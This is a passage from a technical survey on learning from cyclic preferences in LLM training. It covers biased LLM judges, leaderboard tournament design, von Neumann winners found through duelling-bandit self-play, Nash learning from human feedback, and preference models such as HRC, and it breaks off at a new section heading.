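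*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem when developers use LLM judges instead of people. A judge might be too generous to bulleted answers on coding prompts and too harsh on them for essays. The two errors can cancel in a random sample, but if a query rule mostly picks coding prompts, the first outweighs the second. Checking the judge against human votes beforehand doesn't prevent this, because the check applies to the original mix of comparisons.

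Du and colleagues model the judge's log-odds as the difference between two human reward scores plus a term for the judge's bias. They choose the pairs that reveal most about the human scores after allowing for the bias, giving priority to errors that would affect the trained policy. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 LLM judges, this reduced the average regret of the resulting policy by 29.1% compared with a similar design that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. The bias term can vary from pair to pair, so it could absorb some of a judge's cyclic preferences. But the method assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it offers no such protection against cycles in human preferences.

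The target of random sampling is therefore known, which is an advantage that comparisons of efficiency leave out. Random sampling may also not be much less efficient than active selection. The active method in *Random Is Hard to Beat* looked for cases where the LLM being trained was uncertain, then filtered them by the difference in reward, and it gained little or nothing over random pairs.

### Fixed baselines and tournaments

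Leaderboard developers also have to choose which pairs to compare, but they rank LLMs rather than responses. Comparing every LLM with one fixed baseline requires the fewest comparisons. AlpacaEval does this with GPT-4-Turbo and ranks the other LLMs by how often they beat it. Since the others are never compared with each other, the results can't contain loops, and some set of scores always fits them.

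The ranking then depends on the baseline. If the three responses in Xing's example were LLMs, using C as the baseline would put B four units ahead of A. With B as the baseline, A would come first. With A as the baseline, A would again come first and the other two would tie.

Xu and colleagues measured this effect by ranking 20 LLMs with each one in turn as the baseline and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the LLMs had the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% had the same position in any two rankings. These figures may overstate how much the rankings differ, because swapping two neighbours changes two positions. But the rankings differed even though the average preferences between LLMs contained no full cycles.

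Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every LLM is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. Because all pairs are equally common, the fit ranks the LLMs by average win rate, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed. The tournament is therefore a way to find a Borda winner among LLMs.

Xu and colleagues tested the rankings against the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, was 63.2% for AlpacaEval's fixed baseline and 68.4% for the round robin. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, it was 82.1% and 86.3%. Among the 190 pairs of the 20 LLMs, the round robin reduced the number in the wrong order from 35 to 30 without the correction and from 17 to 13 with it, so correcting for length made a much bigger difference than switching to the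 round robin.

The round robin also requires about 153,000 comparisons of responses on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, ten times the roughly 15,300 required with a fixed baseline. Both counts double if each pair is shown in both orders. Some of the round robin's advantage could come simply from having more data.

Xu and colleagues reduce the number of matches with Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which is based on Swiss-system tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results. SWIM estimates a new LLM's score after each match and uses it to choose the next opponent, narrowing down the LLM's rank much like a binary search. Adding an LLM to a leaderboard of 20 takes five matches instead of one against every LLM already there.

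In 2,000 random trials for each leaderboard size, SWIM's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round robin's did. SWIM favours close opponents, so it isn't guaranteed to rank LLMs by their average win rates. Its agreement was probably still close to the round robin's because averaging over prompts had already removed the full cycles. Cycles can remain among responses to a single prompt, so matching close opponents there could change the winner, as it does in Xing's example.

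## Which pairs reveal a von Neumann winner?

A learner can find a von Neumann winner by letting two ordinary bandit algorithms compete for the judge's preference. Most of their comparisons end up between strong responses. In the five-response matrix, the 51–49 pairs that make the Copeland winner hard to identify have no effect on the von Neumann winner. The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on how far from unbeatable a mix the developer will accept. LLMs make the search harder because they may rarely write the response that would beat their usual ones.

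### Two learners and a judge

The von Neumann winner is the best strategy in a game where two players each choose a response, so a learner can look for it by playing the game. Each round has three steps:

1. Two bandit algorithms each draw a response from their own set of weights, without seeing the other's choice.
2. The judge compares the two responses.
3. The algorithm whose response won receives a payout of one and the other receives zero. Both then adjust their weights.

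Ailon, Karnin and Joachims proposed this in 2014 under the name *sparring*. It is also called self-play.

*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) describes Exp3, a typical algorithm for either side. Exp3 keeps a running total for each response and draws responses with probabilities that rise exponentially with their totals. After each round, it divides the payout by the drawn response's probability, to correct for uneven sampling, and adds the result to that response's total.

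Exp3 is a *no-regret* algorithm, so its average reward per round approaches that of the best single response. Over T rounds with K responses, its expected total reward is at most about √(2KT ln K) below that response's total, even if the rewards change arbitrarily. Self-play requires this robustness because each side's rewards depend on the other side's choices.

The average of each side's weights then approaches a von Neumann winner. To see why, suppose that each side's average payout is within r of what the best single response would have earned. The two payouts always add up to one, so for any responses b and c,

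[b's win rate against the second side's average mix] + [c's win rate against the first side's average mix] ≤ 1 + 2r.

Any mix wins half its comparisons with itself, so some response b wins at least half its comparisons with the second side's mix. So no response c beats the first side's mix more than 1/2 + 2r of the time. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact version, in which the two sides' average regrets add up to the distance of their average play from equilibrium.

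With five responses, Exp3's worst-case bound guarantees a mix that loses by at most about eight percentage points after 10,000 comparisons and 0.8 points after a million. The guarantee applies only to average play. At any moment, one side may favour A while the other moves towards C to beat it.

When self-play chooses which pairs to compare, it mostly picks strong responses. Once both sides are near the winning mix in the five-response matrix, they draw A, B and C about equally often and rarely draw D or E. About a third of the draws pair a response with itself, and the developer can settle those with a coin toss instead of asking the judge. The rest are split roughly evenly among A–B, B–C and C–A.

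Responses outside the von Neumann winner's mix add little to the long-run regret. *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits* (Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm whose regret grows as √(sT) instead of √(KT) when the von Neumann winner is unique. Here s is the number of responses in the mix, K is the total number of responses, and T is the number of comparisons. With 100 responses and a mix of three, the long-run regret is almost six times smaller. Ito and colleagues get a similar bound with a simpler algorithm, Tsallis-INF, and don't require a unique winner. In their bound, responses outside the mix add regret that grows only with the logarithm of T.

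### Regret in a cycle and across prompts

Measuring regret against a single response fails in a cycle, because the total can become negative. Dudík and colleagues instead measure it against the fixed response that would have done best against all the responses shown. In the five-response matrix, a learner that always showed A would accumulate regret, because C would have beaten it 60% of the time. A learner that drew every response from the winning mix would have no regret on average, since no fixed response beats the mix more than half the time. A learner therefore can't do well on this measure by settling on one member of the cycle.

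Self-play also extends to many prompts. A *policy* is a rule that picks a response for each prompt, and the winner is a mix of policies that no single policy beats more than half the time. Two copies of the Exp4.P algorithm play each other, and their regret grows as √(KT ln N) for N policies, so going from a thousand policies to a million increases the regret by only about 40%. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the prompts and preferences. However, the algorithm has to store a weight for every policy, which is impractical when there are very many.

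For large sets of policies, Dudík and colleagues collect all the comparisons before solving the game. For each prompt, they draw two of the K possible responses uniformly at random and ask for one comparison. To estimate how one policy does against another, they use only the prompts where the drawn pair matches the two policies' choices, and multiply those results by K² to make up for the rest. With 30 responses, only about one comparison in 900 can be used for any particular match-up, but the same dataset can be used for all of them. One pair per prompt can therefore be enough to find a winning mix of policies, even though it can't show whether the preferences on any one prompt form a cycle.

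The method needs about K times as many comparisons as self-play for the same accuracy, ignoring constants, but its pairs don't depend on earlier results. Dudík and colleagues note that large companies often lack the infrastructure to update their choice of comparisons as results arrive.

Self-play also works when a response is built in steps. Wang and colleagues prove that two independent learners can then find the von Neumann winner if the judge's preference depends only on the final state. If the preference depends on the whole sequence of steps, they use a different method that fits a model of the preferences.

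### An urn that finds the mix

A much simpler procedure leads to nearly the same mix. The procedure in Brandl and Brandt's *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) starts with an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and says which option is better. The losing ball gets the winner's label, and both go back into the urn. With a small probability r, a randomly drawn ball gets a random label instead.

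Brandl and Brandt prove that, if the urn is large enough, the long-run shares of the winning labels almost surely settle close to a von Neumann winner. A smaller r brings them closer, but r can't be zero, because then all labels except one would eventually disappear.

The urn works because a label becomes more common when it wins more than half its comparisons with a randomly drawn ball. Suppose half the balls say A, a quarter say B and a quarter say C, with preferences as in the five-response matrix. C beats a random ball 52.5% of the time, A 50% and B 47.5%. C therefore becomes more common first, and A declines only once there are more C balls, because A usually loses to C. When all three have equal shares, each wins half the time. D and E would then win less than half, so both tend to disappear until a random relabelling brings them back.

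Drawing pairs from the urn works much like self-play, but nobody has to calculate weights or remember past votes. It also adapts when voters leave or change their minds. Voters who care only about the current round have no reason to misreport their preferences, though a voter who thinks ahead may be able to influence later draws.

The main drawback is that the guarantee applies to the long run. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that a good approximation may require a very large urn and very many rounds. They give practical bounds on the urn's size only for preferences with a Condorcet winner, where the mix is a single response anyway.

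### Which results the mix depends on

Suppose the learner gets the 51–49 pair in the five-response matrix backwards and concludes that D beats A 51% of the time. This error would change the Copeland winner but not the von Neumann winner, because the mix of A, B and C would still beat D 52.7% of the time, down from 53.3%.

The table shows how much each result could change, with the others fixed, before the equal mix stopped being the winner.

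| Pair | True probability | When the equal mix stops winning |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 60% each | As soon as one of them changes |
| A over D | 51% | Below 41% |
| B over D | 49% | Below 39% |
| C over D | 60% | Below 50% |
| A over E | 55% | Below 47% |
| B over E | 55% | Below 47% |
| C over E | 48% | Below 40% |
| D over E | 95% | Never |

The 95% result that makes D the Borda winner is irrelevant to finding the von Neumann winner. The results against D and E matter only through their averages, which leave room for error. Only the results among A, B and C have to be precise, because they determine the weights.

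Even there, a large error in the weights may matter little. Suppose C beats A only 51% of the time. The rule for three-way cycles then gives A, B and C weights in the ratio 10 to 1 to 10, or about 48%, 5% and 48%. If C instead beats A 49% of the time, A beats every other response and gets all the weight. This two-point change more than doubles A's share, much like the jump in Khalaf and colleagues' example with English and Spanish speakers.

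Yet a developer who used the wrong answer of the two would lose very little. If C beats A 51% of the time, always choosing A loses to C by one percentage point and beats everything else. If C beats A only 49% of the time, the mix loses only to A, by about 0.95 points. Finding out which answer is right would take about as many comparisons as the A–D pair needs for the Copeland winner, and would gain the developer at most one point.

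The same reasoning works for any matrix. Suppose the learner computes a von Neumann winner from estimated probabilities that are all within ε of the truth. According to the estimates, that mix is preferred to each response at least half the time. Its true win rate against a response is a weighted average of true probabilities, each at most ε below its estimate, so the true win rate is at least 1/2 − ε. Dudík and colleagues prove a more general version that allows the estimated game to be solved approximately.

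Errors on pairs outside the mix don't affect this average. A developer who can accept a small shortfall should therefore aim for accurate win rates among the strong responses and enough results against the others to show that they don't beat the mix, but doesn't have to determine the winner of every near-tie.

### What an approximate winner costs

No finite number of comparisons can identify the exact mix, because its weights depend on the exact sizes of the gaps. A learner can instead certify that no response beats the mix by more than some tolerance. The next table shows how many comparisons this takes for the equal mix of A, B and C, in the same units as before. It assumes that the learner already has the right mix and only needs to check it.

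| Tolerance | Comparisons among A, B and C | Against D | Against E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 267 | 144 | 170 | 581 |
| 2 points | 1,667 | 352 | 459 | 2,478 |
| 1 point | 6,667 | 533 | 744 | 7,944 |

At a tolerance of five points, the check takes fewer units than finding the Borda winner, which takes about 816. At a tolerance of one point, it takes about a third of the 23,205 units needed to certify the Copeland winner. At half a point, it takes more units than certifying the Copeland winner, because halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the comparisons needed among A, B and C.

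A learner that doesn't know the mix also has to find it, and how best to choose pairs for this is less well understood. The simplest case is a matrix with a Condorcet winner. Both players always choosing the Condorcet winner is a *pure equilibrium*, meaning that neither gains by switching. *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for finding it by elimination. In a preference matrix, the method looks for an opponent against which the middling responses do especially badly. It then compares all the remaining responses with that opponent and drops the worse half.

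Up to logarithmic factors, this takes as many comparisons as confirming each of the winner's wins. The method of Saad and colleagues can use fewer when losers beat one another by clear margins.

Self-play can also identify a Condorcet winner, but Maiti and colleagues' bound for it counts every response as needing as many comparisons as the closest pair. Suppose the winner beats 28 rivals by 20 points each and one by two points. Ignoring constants and logarithms, elimination takes about 3,200 comparisons, while the bound for self-play is 150,000. Self-play does, however, keep regret low while it learns.

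Less is known when the winner is a mix of responses. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, show that when one player has only two options, some matrices need far fewer comparisons than the worst case. Their result doesn't cover cycles, which need at least three options on each side. Maiti (2025), in *Open Problem*, poses the general question of how few noisy samples are enough to find an approximate equilibrium of a given matrix.

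Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee*, made some progress on matrices of any size. Their method first samples every pair equally and solves the estimated game by linear programming. It then leaves out one response at a time and drops any whose removal hardly changes the solution. In the five-response matrix, this should remove D and E. The method uses its remaining samples on the responses that are left and keeps solving the smaller game.

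For a tolerance of ε, the number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so halving the tolerance only doubles the number of samples. However, the tolerance applies to the *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over many runs. A single run may be further off, and Jiang and Zhang note that a guarantee for one answer would require running the method several times. The bound also grows with the number of pairs and becomes very large for some matrices, so it doesn't settle Maiti's question.

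### When an LLM writes the responses

Self-play can try every response on a fixed list, but an LLM can compare only the responses it writes, and it may hardly ever write the most important one. Suppose an LLM often writes A, B, D and E but almost never C. A beats B, D and E, so self-play would settle on A as if it were a Condorcet winner. Only comparing A with C would show that the judge prefers C to A 60% of the time.

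Several online methods address this by changing where the second response comes from. They belong to *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains an LLM towards the equilibrium of a game between two policies. A policy here is an LLM's probability distribution over responses. The first policy's payoff is

[probability that the judge prefers policy 1 to policy 2] − β × KL(policy 1) + β × KL(policy 2),

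where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy, usually the LLM before preference training. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, but it also pulls the target away from the von Neumann winner and towards the reference policy. A smaller β weakens that pull.

In plain self-play, both responses come from the current policy, so updating the policy doesn't help if it never generates the response that would expose its weakness. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that INPO, a plain self-play method, can need a number of samples that grows exponentially in 1/β. In the case they construct, with β at 0.01, INPO has a 95% chance of still being far from equilibrium after about 900 million samples.

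In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) draw the second response of each pair from the reference policy. After each comparison, their method fits a model of the judge's preferences and computes that model's equilibrium policy. It then draws the first response of the next pair from this policy, with no adjustment for uncertainty.

This can work because the penalty limits how far the equilibrium can move from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues prove that every candidate for the equilibrium makes each response at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. If β is 1, that factor is about 2.7, so a response that the reference policy almost never produces stays rare in every candidate, and missing it does little harm. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and a response that the reference policy produces once in 22,000 attempts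 could become common.

The regret of greedy sampling grows only as log T, multiplied by exp(1/β) and a measure of how complex the possible preference models are. The proof assumes a finite set of preference models that includes the true one. This regret counts only the policy that produces the first response, so it leaves out any loss from showing users a response from the old model in every comparison.

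Ye and colleagues (2024) choose the second response more deliberately. According to Wu and colleagues, it comes from an "enhancer" policy built to make the comparison with the current policy as uncertain as possible. In the example with A and C, an enhancer could choose C because the judge has rarely compared it with A. Regret grows as √T, and Nan and colleagues note that the bound has no exponential factor. But the method needs an explicit preference model and a subroutine that solves the game, both of which take a lot of computation for LLMs.

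Which guarantee is better depends on β. After a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000. Ignoring other constants, the bound for greedy sampling is lower only if β is above about 0.23. The largest β in Nan and colleagues' LLM experiments was 0.0025, for which exp(1/β) has 174 digits. Greedy sampling might still perform well at that setting, but the bound is no reason to expect it. In Wu and colleagues' own simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

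Nan and colleagues' method, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), avoids both the preference model and the game solver. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw new pairs of responses, one from an earlier version of the policy and one from an explorer policy.
2. Have the judge compare all the responses collected so far with fresh ones from the current policy, to estimate their win rates.
3. Update the policy using these win rates, with an extra term that keeps it close to the previous version.
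4. Choose the next explorer. It should write responses on which the new policy could still differ most from some alternative policy, given how little the existing pairs say about that difference.

ENPO's regret grows as √T without an exponential factor. The proof assumes a finite set of policies that contains the reference policy, the equilibrium and, except very near the equilibrium, every update the method aims for. It also limits how much a response's probability can differ between policies. A variant, BENPO, reduces this growth to log T, again without an exponential factor. It searches for an informative opposing response to each prompt but needs a preference model and a game solver.

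| Method | Source of the second response | Growth of regret | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Current policy | Can stay proportional to T for a time exponential in 1/β | No general regret guarantee |
| Greedy sampling | Reference policy | exp(1/β) × log T | Preference model, game solver |
| Ye and colleagues' method | Policy chosen for uncertainty | √T | Preference model, game solver |
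| ENPO | Explorer policy | √T | Suitable set of policies, growing batches |
| BENPO | Informative response to each prompt | log T | Preference model, game solver |

These rates are in rounds, and one round of ENPO can take many comparisons. In the version with the guarantee, round t requires about t³ comparisons, so 100 rounds take about 26 million. Halving the bound on the average distance from equilibrium takes four times as many rounds and about 256 times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues did not try to minimise this number and expect that better sampling could reduce it. For actual training they use DENPO, a lighter version that replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation. The proof doesn't cover DENPO, but DENPO's best setting scored higher than INPO in their tests.

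## What happens when a model is trained on cyclic preferences?

In a test with a known preference cycle among three colour names, an LLM trained with self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while one trained with standard RLHF always gave the same colour. But only the self-play run had settings that push the answers towards an even spread, so the result may have little to do with the cycle. On ordinary prompts, methods designed for cyclic preferences often beat standard ones, but they keep most of the gain with a Bradley-Terry reward, which cannot represent a cycle. None of these experiments trained an LLM on full-length responses known to form cycles.

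### The objective and its penalty

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a *preference model*, a network that reads both responses and predicts which one people will prefer. They then train the policy towards the equilibrium of the game described earlier, in which β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the equilibrium policy π, the probability of each response y satisfies

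π(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(w(y) / β),

where w(y) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π itself. A response therefore owes its share partly to winning and partly to how often the reference policy already wrote it.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and the reference policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The table shows the equilibrium for several penalties.

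| Penalty β | A | B | C | Highest win rate of any response against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 80% | 10% | 10% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 6.2% | 20.6% | 56.7% |
| 0.008 | 34.2% | 27.5% | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| 0.001 | 33.3% | 32.6% | 34.0% | 50.1% |
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |

With a large penalty, the policy still mostly writes A, and C beats it almost 57% of the time. With a penalty of 0.008, the value in Munos and colleagues' main experiment, the policy is close to the von Neumann winner. The distortion is larger if the reference policy hardly ever writes one of the responses. Even at 0.008, a response that is a million times rarer than another in the reference policy needs a win rate about 11 percentage points higher to appear equally often in the equilibrium. The probabilities of full-length responses can differ by a much larger factor, because each is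 the product of the probabilities of all the words in the response.

With cyclic preferences, a reward model's ranking depends on how often the judge compared each pair. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model mostly avoids this, because it predicts each pair separately. With enough data and a flexible enough network, comparing A with B more often makes the prediction for that pair more accurate without changing the others. The choice of pairs then affects how precise the predictions are, but not the values they converge to.

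### The first results, on summaries

Munos and colleagues trained LLMs to summarise Reddit posts. They fitted a preference model and a reward model of the same size to 92,820 human comparisons. They then trained each policy for 10,000 steps, starting from the same supervised model. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger LLM, judged 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

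| Training | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model, opponent always the starting model | 14.8% | 94.3% |
| Preference model, self-play | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| Preference model, Nash-MD | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| Reward model, RLHF | – | 99.0% |

Nash-MD draws the second response from a blend of the current policy and the starting model. The first three policies had the same preference model and penalty, so the large differences between them come from the choice of opponent. Self-play did no better than RLHF, which suggests that replacing the reward model alone was not enough.

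The comparison with RLHF is less controlled. RLHF used a penalty weight of 0.05 instead of 0.008, and the two weights aren't directly comparable, because a reward has no fixed scale while a preference probability lies between zero and one. Munos and colleagues say that they did not set out to show that one approach is superior. Zeng, Viano and colleagues nevertheless give their 59.8% as the experimental result for Nash learning in an October 2026 tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

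Cycles had almost no part in this result. The published win rates cover 14 policies, which form 364 triples, and only two of the triples are cyclic. In one of them, RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat an averaged policy 51.2% of the time, and the averaged policy beat RLHF 51.0% of the time. All three margins are within sampling error. The Nash-MD policy in the table beat all 13 others, so it was the Condorcet winner. There could still have been cycles among the summaries of individual posts, but Munos and colleagues did not measure them.

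The theory gives little assurance that training had reached the equilibrium. After T steps, an idealised version of Nash-MD is guaranteed to be within a KL distance of 8 / (β² × (T + 1)) from the equilibrium. With β at 0.008 and 10,000 steps, that bound is 12.5, which is loose enough to allow a policy that almost never produces one of the three responses in a three-way cycle. The guarantee also doesn't cover the version for LLMs, which takes simpler steps.

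### Self-play on general prompts

Swamy and colleagues proposed Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) in 2024 and tested it on robotic and game tasks. A separate method with the same full name, abbreviated SPPO, applies the idea to LLMs. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, describe each round as follows:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
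2. A preference model compares them with one another and gives each response an average win rate.
3. Training raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to their distance from one half.

The SPPO experiments used 60,000 prompts and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, SPPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval, a gain of more than 11 percentage points. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached 38.8%. SPPO outperformed repeated rounds of DPO on three other benchmarks.

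Repeated DPO is a useful comparison because it also trains on fresh responses from the current policy, but SPPO differs from it in more than how it handles cycles. Wu and colleagues stress that DPO only widens the gap between the winner's probability and the loser's, which can happen without the winner becoming more likely. SPPO sets a separate target for each response. This difference could help just as much when preferences are transitive.

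As with other forms of self-play, SPPO's guarantee applies only to the average of the policies from all rounds. Developers normally keep only the last policy, which can be far from the von Neumann winner when preferences are cyclic.

### Three colours in a known cycle

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested what a policy learns when the cycle is known in advance. They asked copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small LLM, to pick a favourite colour from red, blue and green. For each experiment they invented a population of voters and generated 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing two colours and one voter at random. They trained one copy with a reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and another with SPO.

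| Invented voters | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same five voters, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three voters in Condorcet's cycle | Always one colour, green in this run | About 33% each |

The first two rows match the theory. Blue is the Condorcet winner with or without green, while red is the Borda winner only when green is included.

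The last row also matches the theory's prediction, but the two runs differed in several ways. For SPO, Maura-Rivero and colleagues increased the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its answers, and made a tenth of every batch a uniform sample of the three colours. SPO also received the exact vote shares from the dataset, whereas RLHF used a trained reward model. SPO ran for 30 epochs and RLHF for four.

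An entropy bonus alone could produce the even split. In a perfectly balanced cycle, the Bradley-Terry scores are equal, so a policy trained on them with an entropy bonus would also produce each colour a third of the time. With 2,048 comparisons, chance would typically leave two scores about 0.06 apart. PPO without any penalty will eventually put all its weight on the colour with the highest score, however small the lead, and neither run had a penalty for leaving the original model. The collapse to green therefore reflects the lack of any term to keep the policy spread across colours, as well as the reward model's inability to represent a cycle.

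A cycle with unequal margins would better test whether training finds the right mix. In the example from Brandl and colleagues with margins of one, three and one, the von Neumann winner gives one option three-fifths of the weight and the others a fifth each. An entropy bonus would pull the policy away from those shares, so reaching them would be good evidence that training had worked. The entropy bonus can't explain the first row of the table, where SPO gave blue almost every time. That row is the clearest evidence that the two methods have different targets, but it contains no cycle.

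### Preference models that can represent cycles

A preference model that processes two responses together can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing K responses with one another takes on the order of K² runs. The General Preference Model (GPM) needs only K runs because it processes each response once, turning it into a list of numbers. In its smallest version, each response becomes an arrow on a flat surface. The log-odds that one response is preferred to another depend on the sine of the angle between their arrows, so three arrows 120 degrees apart form a cycle.

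This version cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three. An arrow beats only those in the half-circle to one side of it, and three arrows in a cycle never fit inside one half-circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists of numbers can solve this for some cycles, but no fixed length works for all of them. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score to the GPM:

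log-odds of i over j = [r(i) − r(j)] + [cyclic term for i and j].

This resembles the split into a score part and a cyclic part, except that a network learns both. The second term is purely cyclic only if the lists of numbers average to zero across responses. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), so the second term may also contain some information about which responses are better overall.

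To test the models on known cycles, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each prompt has four responses rated on criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They picked three responses and three criteria so that A was better than B on one criterion, B better than C on another, and C better than A on the third. They labelled each pair using only the criterion chosen for it, so the labels were certain to form a cycle. In a second dataset, they added a fourth response that beat the other three on all the selected criteria.

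On the second dataset, accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned which response was dominant, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC learned the dominant response faster than a GPM with four numbers per response and ended up more accurate. A GPM with two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle. A Bradley-Terry model could get at most two of the three cyclic pairs right, so its accuracy could be at most 83%, or five of the six pairs.

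These datasets come closest to a test on real responses, but Huang and colleagues used them only to fit preference models and did not train an LLM to write responses under those preferences.

HRC's advantage is much smaller on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that asks a model to pick the best of four responses. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, HRC scored 70.95% and Bradley-Terry scored 70.10%. Huang and colleagues emphasise the category with several equally good answers, where HRC scored 74.51% (76 of 102 questions) and the other two models each scored 73.53% (75 of 102).

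### How much of the gain comes from cycles

Huang and colleagues also ran the comparison that best separates the effect of cycles from other causes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SPPO for three rounds, with five new responses to each prompt per round, and varied only the preference model between runs. They had trained the preference models on 80,000 general-purpose comparisons, not on the cyclic datasets. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for preference models built on Gemma-2B and the second is for those built on Llama-3.1-8B. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of ten.

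| Preference model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 33.1% | 29.9% | 8.07 |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1%, 40.6% | 40.9%, 43.7% | 8.08, 7.99 |
| GPM | 40.3%, 41.1% | 42.1%, 41.2% | 7.70, 7.55 |
| HRC | 43.0%, 40.6% | 43.6%, 44.6% | 8.11, 8.21 |
| HRC with changing weights | 44.8%, 41.9% | 46.8%, 44.7% | 8.24, 7.86 |

With the Gemma-2B models, Bradley-Terry gained 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval, compared with 9.9 for HRC. With the Llama models, it gained 7.4 points, compared with 7.5. On Arena-Hard, Bradley-Terry gained 11.0 points to HRC's 13.7 with Gemma, and 13.8 to 14.7 with Llama. So most of HRC's improvement came from self-play with an ordinary score. The GPM can also represent cycles, but compared with Bradley-Terry it did about as well on AlpacaEval, had mixed results on Arena-Hard and did worse on MT-Bench.

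HRC's remaining lead may not come from cycles either. It was slightly more accurate than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2, and a more accurate judge could improve training even if nobody's preferences were cyclic. Many of the differences are also small compared with the noise. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points if each prompt is scored as a win or a loss. Using the same prompts for every policy reduces the noise when comparing them, but Huang and colleagues report only one score per setting.

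The last row of the table is for a method that changes the weights of HRC's two parts from round to round. In round t, the score part has weight 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part 1 − λ/√t. Huang and colleagues tried nine values of λ with the Llama preference model, including these five:

| λ | Weight of score part, rounds 1–3 | Weight of cyclic part, rounds 1–3 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.3% |
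| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.7% |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% |
| 1 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.9% |
| 2 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.2% |

Huang and colleagues interpret this as support for learning the overall ranking first and the cyclic details later. But with only three rounds, the best setting never gives the cyclic part half its normal weight. When λ is 2, the cyclic part has a negative weight in every round, so training works against it, yet the result is within half a point of the result with normal weights. The cyclic part seems to contribute very little to performance on this benchmark.

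The top row is also odd, because the policy improves by four points over the original LLM even though training works against the score part. The most likely explanation is that the cyclic term also carries ordinary information about quality, as its nonzero average suggests.

These runs change the size of both parts at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the cyclic part. None of them trains HRC as usual and then removes only the cyclic part while training the policy. If a policy trained that way did just as well, the gains could not have come from handling cycles.

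Other experiments point to further causes. Training on fresh responses from the current policy can help even when the treatment of cycles stays the same. Zeng and colleagues cite a test of two methods that both assume the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4 preferred an LLM trained with PPO, which learns from its own new responses, in 42% of comparisons and one trained with DPO on a fixed dataset in 30%, and declared a tie in the rest. A judge that sees both responses may also be better at ordinary comparisons. In the summarisation experiment, the preference model agreed with people on at most about 78% of test pairs and the reward model on 76%. Tuning also matters. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may explain why their ranking of methods differs from that of a later study, which tuned each method separately.

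To test this directly, researchers would need sets of full-length responses with cycles confirmed by repeated comparisons. They could train one policy using a model that gives each response a single score and another using a model that can represent cycles, keeping the algorithm, penalty and number of samples the same. Repeating the experiment on a dataset with equally close but transitive preferences would show whether any advantage of the second policy appears only when preferences are cyclic.

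### What a win rate from an LLM judge can hide

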